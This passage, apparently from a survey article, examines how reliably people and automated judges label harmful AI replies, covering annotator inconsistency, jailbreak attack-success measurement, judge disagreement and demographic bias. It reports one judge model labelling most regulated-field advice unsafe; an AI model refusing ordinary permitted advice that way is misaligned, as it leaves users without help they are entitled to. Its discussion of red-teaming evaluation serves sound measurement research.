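| Looking for weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The most extreme annotator rated one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute such differences to wording, but the paired prompts are not clearly equivalent. One app prompt includes the phrase "without exploiting them", while the other is a request for detailed steps. In a different pair, about self-injury, the researchers themselves treated a stated wish to avoid harm as a good reason for a lower rating.

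The averages also suggest that the swings for the app and reactor prompts had different causes. The average for the app prompts barely changed, so many of those swings may be ordinary inconsistency. If wording had caused them, most should have gone in the same direction and moved the average. The average for the reactor prompts fell by 15 points, which could reflect either the wording or a shared view that the second request was less dangerous. Nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice, so the data provide no baseline for ordinary inconsistency.

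Ghafouri and colleagues found exact repeats in PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations with chatbots. In 44 cases, the same person rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator rated a standard greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. These cases show that large swings happen, but not how often, because the researchers had already excluded repeats with smaller gaps. Their figures for similar prompts don't give a clear rate either. They report 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (20%) in the main text, but 24,138 out of 43,933 (55%) in an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold.

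The paper's most striking claim is that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The calculation measures how much a person's ratings vary among different prompts on the same theme, compared with random groups of that person's ratings. It does not use repeated judgements. An annotator who rates every question about weapons 90 and every question about privacy 20 therefore looks consistent, while one who separates dangerous questions from innocent ones within each theme looks inconsistent, even though the second may be more careful.

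In the underlying simulation, panels of five drawn from the more "consistent" half of annotators reversed 17 majority labels, and panels from the less consistent half reversed 11. Dividing the annotators at random would probably have reversed some labels too, but Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many. The more consistent half also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Removing the less consistent half would therefore make the labels stricter, but nothing in the data shows that they would be more accurate.

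The paper's practical advice is sounder than this calculation. It recommends repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That is enough to identify someone who answers almost at random, but not to rank careful annotators. A person who is 90% consistent would match 18 of 20 earlier labels on average, and matching 16 or all 20 would not be surprising.

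To measure the effect of wording, researchers need to give the same people both identical and reworded prompts. If 12% of ratings moved by more than 30 points when the prompt was identical and 17% did when it was reworded, the new wording would account for about five percentage points, and the other 12 would be ordinary inconsistency.

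## Comparisons of human labels with automated judges

An automated judge can label thousands of replies in an afternoon, but it still needs a standard for labelling them. The simplest judges search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count any reply without one as harmful. Classifiers learn theirs from labelled examples. Other judges are general-purpose language models that follow a written prompt, which may be one sentence or a rulebook of several hundred lines.

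### Borrowed definitions of harm

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers to see where their definitions of harm came from. Only five papers developed their own. Another 23 gave none, 23 adopted one from earlier work, and 18 left the definition to the judging model (some papers did more than one of these). Classifiers were the most common judges, used in 39 papers, while 35 papers used language models and 13 used people.

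A ready-made classifier may lack categories that a researcher needs. OpenAI's Moderation tool, for example, has no category for misinformation, so a study that relies on it will mostly miss fake news. The review covers academic papers up to June 2025 and may not describe testing inside companies.

### Eight judges, one set of replies

Wan and colleagues then ran eight judges from these papers on the same 1,040 replies, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. The first author labelled every reply without seeing the judges' verdicts and counted 48 successful attacks.

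| Judge | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Kappa with the author | Successes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author | 4.2% | 5.0% | | | |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 0.69 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 0.79 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.65 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 0.21 | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.65 | 16 | 16 |
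| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 0.76 | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.71 | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 0.81 | 9 | 8 |

All eight judges gave the same verdict on 928 replies, nearly all of them harmless. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies the author labeled as successes. Raw agreement does not show this problem. OpenAI Moderation matched the author on 92% of replies, but a judge that never flagged anything would have matched on 95%.

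Two automated judges disagreed about whether Llama 2 or Llama 3 was more vulnerable. The HarmBench classifier gave Llama 2 more than twice the attack success rate of Llama 3, while OpenAI Moderation did the reverse. The author's labels show no real difference between the models. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 replies that the author labeled as successful attacks, and 14 of those 16 were replies to requests for misinformation such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 Llama 3 replies, 32 of which were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. After Wan and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference found by OpenAI Moderation remained significant, so the HarmBench result could be due to chance.

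Because one person did all the human labeling, the kappas measure how closely each judge matches that person's rule. Someone who counted absurd fake news as harmful might rank the judges differently. But flagging a refusal to help build a bomb as harmful is a mistake under almost any definition of harm.

A study's scoring rule can matter as much as its choice of judge. When Wan and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more from the 1–5 judge as successes, the success rate was 4.6%. Counting only scores of 5, as some papers do, reduced it to 1.3%. Comparisons between attack methods are safer when the difference is large. A second, much stronger method had success rates between 66% and 97% across the eight judges, and it scored higher than the first method under all of them.

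### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first is that both rates must estimate the same kind of quantity. They examine a published comparison in which one attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first method generated 392 replies to each request and put forward the most promising one, while the second generated one. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is

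1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%

The second condition is that the judge must measure success validly, which includes making similar errors on both sides of the comparison. Equal accuracy does not ensure this. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two models each give harmful replies half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

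In Wan and colleagues' test, the HarmBench classifier matched the author's labels on 98% of Llama 2's replies and 97% of Llama 3's, but it caught 17 of 22 successful attacks against Llama 2 and only 10 of 26 against Llama 3. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have overlooked these misses.

Even a perfect judge cannot make up for badly chosen requests. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests that another team had written to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They found that answering would clearly break the rules for one request and clearly not for two, and that the other seven were borderline. The other team had reported success rates above 80% in this category and treated them as evidence that the models were unsafe.

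### The same reply in other words

An automated judge's verdicts can change when the wording does, although software should be more repeatable than a tired crowdworker. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge replies in English and in machine translations into five other languages. Some replies answered 56 requests about violence and other obvious harms, and the rest answered 300 requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance.

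For the obvious harms, alpha between a judge's safety labels in different languages was at least 0.75 for four of the six judges. For the advice and decisions, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.58 for five judges, although their raw agreement was 80% or more. The sixth judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave all these replies the same label in every language, so alpha could not be calculated. GPT-4o-mini had also written the replies, so it could have been favouring its own work, but three other judges were almost as uniform.

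Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe, explaining that a language model should not give advice in regulated fields. That policy is defensible, but a developer using the model as a judge might adopt it without knowing. The model may also have reached its verdict some other way, since Oesterling and colleagues warn that models' stated reasons may not reflect how they actually decide.

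Translation errors may have caused some of the inconsistency. The judges also ran at their default settings, which normally allow some randomness. Judging the same English text twice would have shown how much of the inconsistency came from that randomness. Repeatability is still an advantage of automated judges when a developer fixes the settings and the wording. Models can also apply long rules more uniformly than people, as Berlin and Swanda found for non-violent crime.

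*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with 6,442 human-verified labels from attack tests. It finds that the judges overestimate attack success and are on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. By contrast, several judges matched the author well in Wan and colleagues' results. Selection could explain part of the difference, because an attacker who keeps every attempt a judge counts as successful will also keep failed attempts that the judge misclassified.

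### Agreement with fallible labels

Researchers usually validate an automated judge by comparing it with people. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label 41,944 replies, which would take one person about 700 hours at one minute per reply. Two people also labelled 1,050 of the replies.

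| Pair | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First and second annotator | 92.6% | 0.66 |
| First annotator and judge | 95.4% | 0.83 |
| Second annotator and judge | 92.6% | 0.67 |

The judge agreed with the first annotator more than the two annotators agreed with each other, probably because its threshold for harm was similar to the first annotator's. The first annotator labelled 161 replies harmful, the judge 163 and the second annotator only 103. These totals imply that the first annotator flagged 68 replies that the second passed, and the second flagged only 10 that the first passed, so their thresholds evidently differed. If Mishra and colleagues had used only one annotator's labels, they would have reported a kappa of either 0.83 or 0.67 for the same judge, depending on the annotator.

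The sample can't show how often the judge errs on the full dataset, because it was evidently not a simple random sample. The judge labelled 15.5% of the sampled replies harmful but only 3.7% of all replies.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) reports a similar check of automatic labels for whether a model took its answer from the passages supplied to it. The labels matched each of three annotators 77% to 82% of the time, about as often as the annotators matched one another (75% to 81%). This suggests that the automatic labels were about as good as another annotator's. The paper concludes that they are closer to the consensus than any single annotator, because they matched the majority vote 82.8% of the time, but a majority vote is easier to match than one person's label.

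The annotators in that study also tended to wrongly blame the model when it faithfully repeated a false statement from a passage. They were apparently judging whether the answer was true instead of where it came from. Changing the automatic labels to match theirs would have raised agreement but made the labels worse.

Agreement can be misleading. Suppose each item has two possible labels and an annotator is right 84% of the time, as estimated earlier for InstructGPT's contractors.

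| Judge | Accuracy | Agreement with the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 84% |
| Wrong on 10% of items, independently of the annotator | 90% | 77% |
| Repeats half of the annotator's mistakes and makes no others | 92% | 92% |

When automated judges are scored by their agreement with human labels, a judge that copies the annotators' mistakes scores higher than one that is always correct. A judge trained on those annotators' labels is especially likely to copy their mistakes. Checking a judge's accuracy therefore requires an independent review that includes items on which the judge and the annotators agree.

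### Which people a judge resembles

When annotators have different values, an automated judge can match their average rating and still miss the differences between groups. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared GPT-4's safety ratings with those of 112 DICES annotators. GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.59 with the share of annotators who had called a conversation unsafe, while the median annotator's correlated at 0.51. The average rating of three randomly chosen annotators correlated at 0.72.

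GPT-4 tended to accept bland medical, legal or personal advice that most annotators considered unsafe. It was stricter than they were about stereotypes and about chatbots that failed to challenge hateful remarks. Movva and colleagues had too little data to tell whether GPT-4 agreed with some racial groups more than others. They also asked it which of two groups had found a conversation more unsafe, and its answers had no detectable relation to the actual differences in the groups' ratings. Those differences were noisy because the groups were small, which would have lowered even a good model's score.

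Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 newer models rate the politeness, intimacy and offensiveness of short texts. When the prompt included no demographic information, the models' ratings were generally closest to those of White, college-educated annotators. They then told the models to answer as a member of a particular group. The table shows results for models trained to follow instructions, in points on the five-point scale.

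| Group and task | Group's real difference from the average | Change in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Black annotators, offensiveness | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| Asian annotators, politeness | −0.11 | +0.12 |

The models' ratings overstated one difference, showed another that was absent from the human labels, and reversed the third. Asking a model to answer as a Black annotator made its offensiveness ratings less similar to those of Black annotators than giving it no profile.

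Each text had only about six ratings, so one or two people often represented a whole group. When Occhipinti and colleagues allowed for unequal numbers of annotators, the gaps between groups shrank, but the instruction-following models still matched White annotators best.

Before instruction training, the same models' ratings moved closer to those of every group when the models were given its profile. Instruction training also made their ratings much less varied, with most of the probability on one or two of the five options. Developers often use human preference labels in this training, so a judge may reproduce the views of earlier annotators. Because the study compared finished models, it cannot show whether the labels or something else in the training caused the change.

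In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue for using models to estimate group opinion. They asked models what percentage of men, women or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, and compared the answers with labels from at least 50 members of each group. A single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five group members' own labels.

That is useful for a developer who can afford only a few labels, but the standard is low. If 70% of women find a comment toxic, the average of *k* women's yes-or-no labels has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 / *k*, or 0.042 for five women. A model that is always 20 percentage points off has a squared error of 0.04, which is lower than the error for five women but higher than the 0.035 for six. Hiring more women keeps reducing the error, whereas asking the same model again barely reduces it.

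The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Amin and colleagues tested averages for gender groups, while Occhipinti and colleagues found the largest gaps between racial groups. Amin and colleagues also report that people are still better than models at detecting how groups differ, and they recommend human annotators for small or underrepresented groups. They found that asking a model to reason first could make its estimates worse, because it began to apply a standard of toxicity, which is a prescriptive task, instead of predicting opinion, which is a descriptive one.

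Automated judges may also be less reliable on text about some groups. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a language model matched 86.4% of the original human labels for hate speech. Its F1 score was 0.75 to 0.77 for text about Asian, Black or non-binary people, and above 0.95 for text about Christians or Mormons. This gap is a reason to check the lower-scoring categories, but it doesn't measure bias, because F1 depends partly on how common hate speech is in each category and the human labels may also be wrong.

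### Automated fact-checking

In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which splits a long answer into separate claims, searches Google for each one and has a language model decide whether the results support it. Its creators reported that it sometimes outperformed non-expert annotators, according to Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*

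Findeis and colleagues adapted SAFE to compare pairs of long answers and tested it on pairs in which they had added factual errors to one answer. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o picked the better answer 63% of the time, and fact-checking raised this to 81%. With a more detailed prompt, in which it had to write its own answer first, GPT-4o reached 78% without searching, and fact-checking added only two points. Three human annotators declared ties on 18% of pairs and averaged 77% on the rest. Counting each tie as half right lowers their average to about 72%.

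OpenAI used a similar method for GPT-5. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), human annotators and a model with web access agreed on 75% of factual claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the model tended to catch more real errors than the annotators. This is plausible, given how many errors Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed, but OpenAI did not publish how many disagreements it inspected or how often each side was right. The 75% is also hard to interpret without the share of claims that each side marked false. If both had marked 15% false, they would have agreed on 74.5% by chance.

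SAFE does much worse on specialist material. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested it on claims from AI-written research reports and found it 55.9% accurate. It recognised only 41% of the supported claims, partly because these claims often depend on details spread across a whole paper that search snippets leave out. The paper's own system, which reads full documents, was 83.4% accurate and cost $1.16 per claim. By comparison, experts and staff spent more than 400 hours building the 944-claim test, or about 25 minutes per claim.

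The comparison favours Huang and colleagues' system because experts had revised the test's labels partly in response to the system's arguments. The researchers acknowledge that such revisions can gradually fit a test to the tendencies of the system that proposes them.

Specialists were also an unreliable standard. Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among those they gave to experts with PhD-level knowledge of the subject. Working alone, the experts labeled 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. They then reviewed the cases in which an automated checker disagreed with them, accepting its verdict only if its evidence was stronger. After three rounds with increasingly capable checkers, their accuracy was 90.9%. The study had no group that reviewed its labels without a checker, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from taking a second look.

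The experts used their own judgment when the checker disagreed with them. In the first round, they accepted its correction in 80% of the cases where they had been wrong and it was right, and they kept their answer in 83% of the cases where they had been right and it was wrong. Both were wrong on 11.2% of the hidden claims, and the experts corrected none of these in that round.
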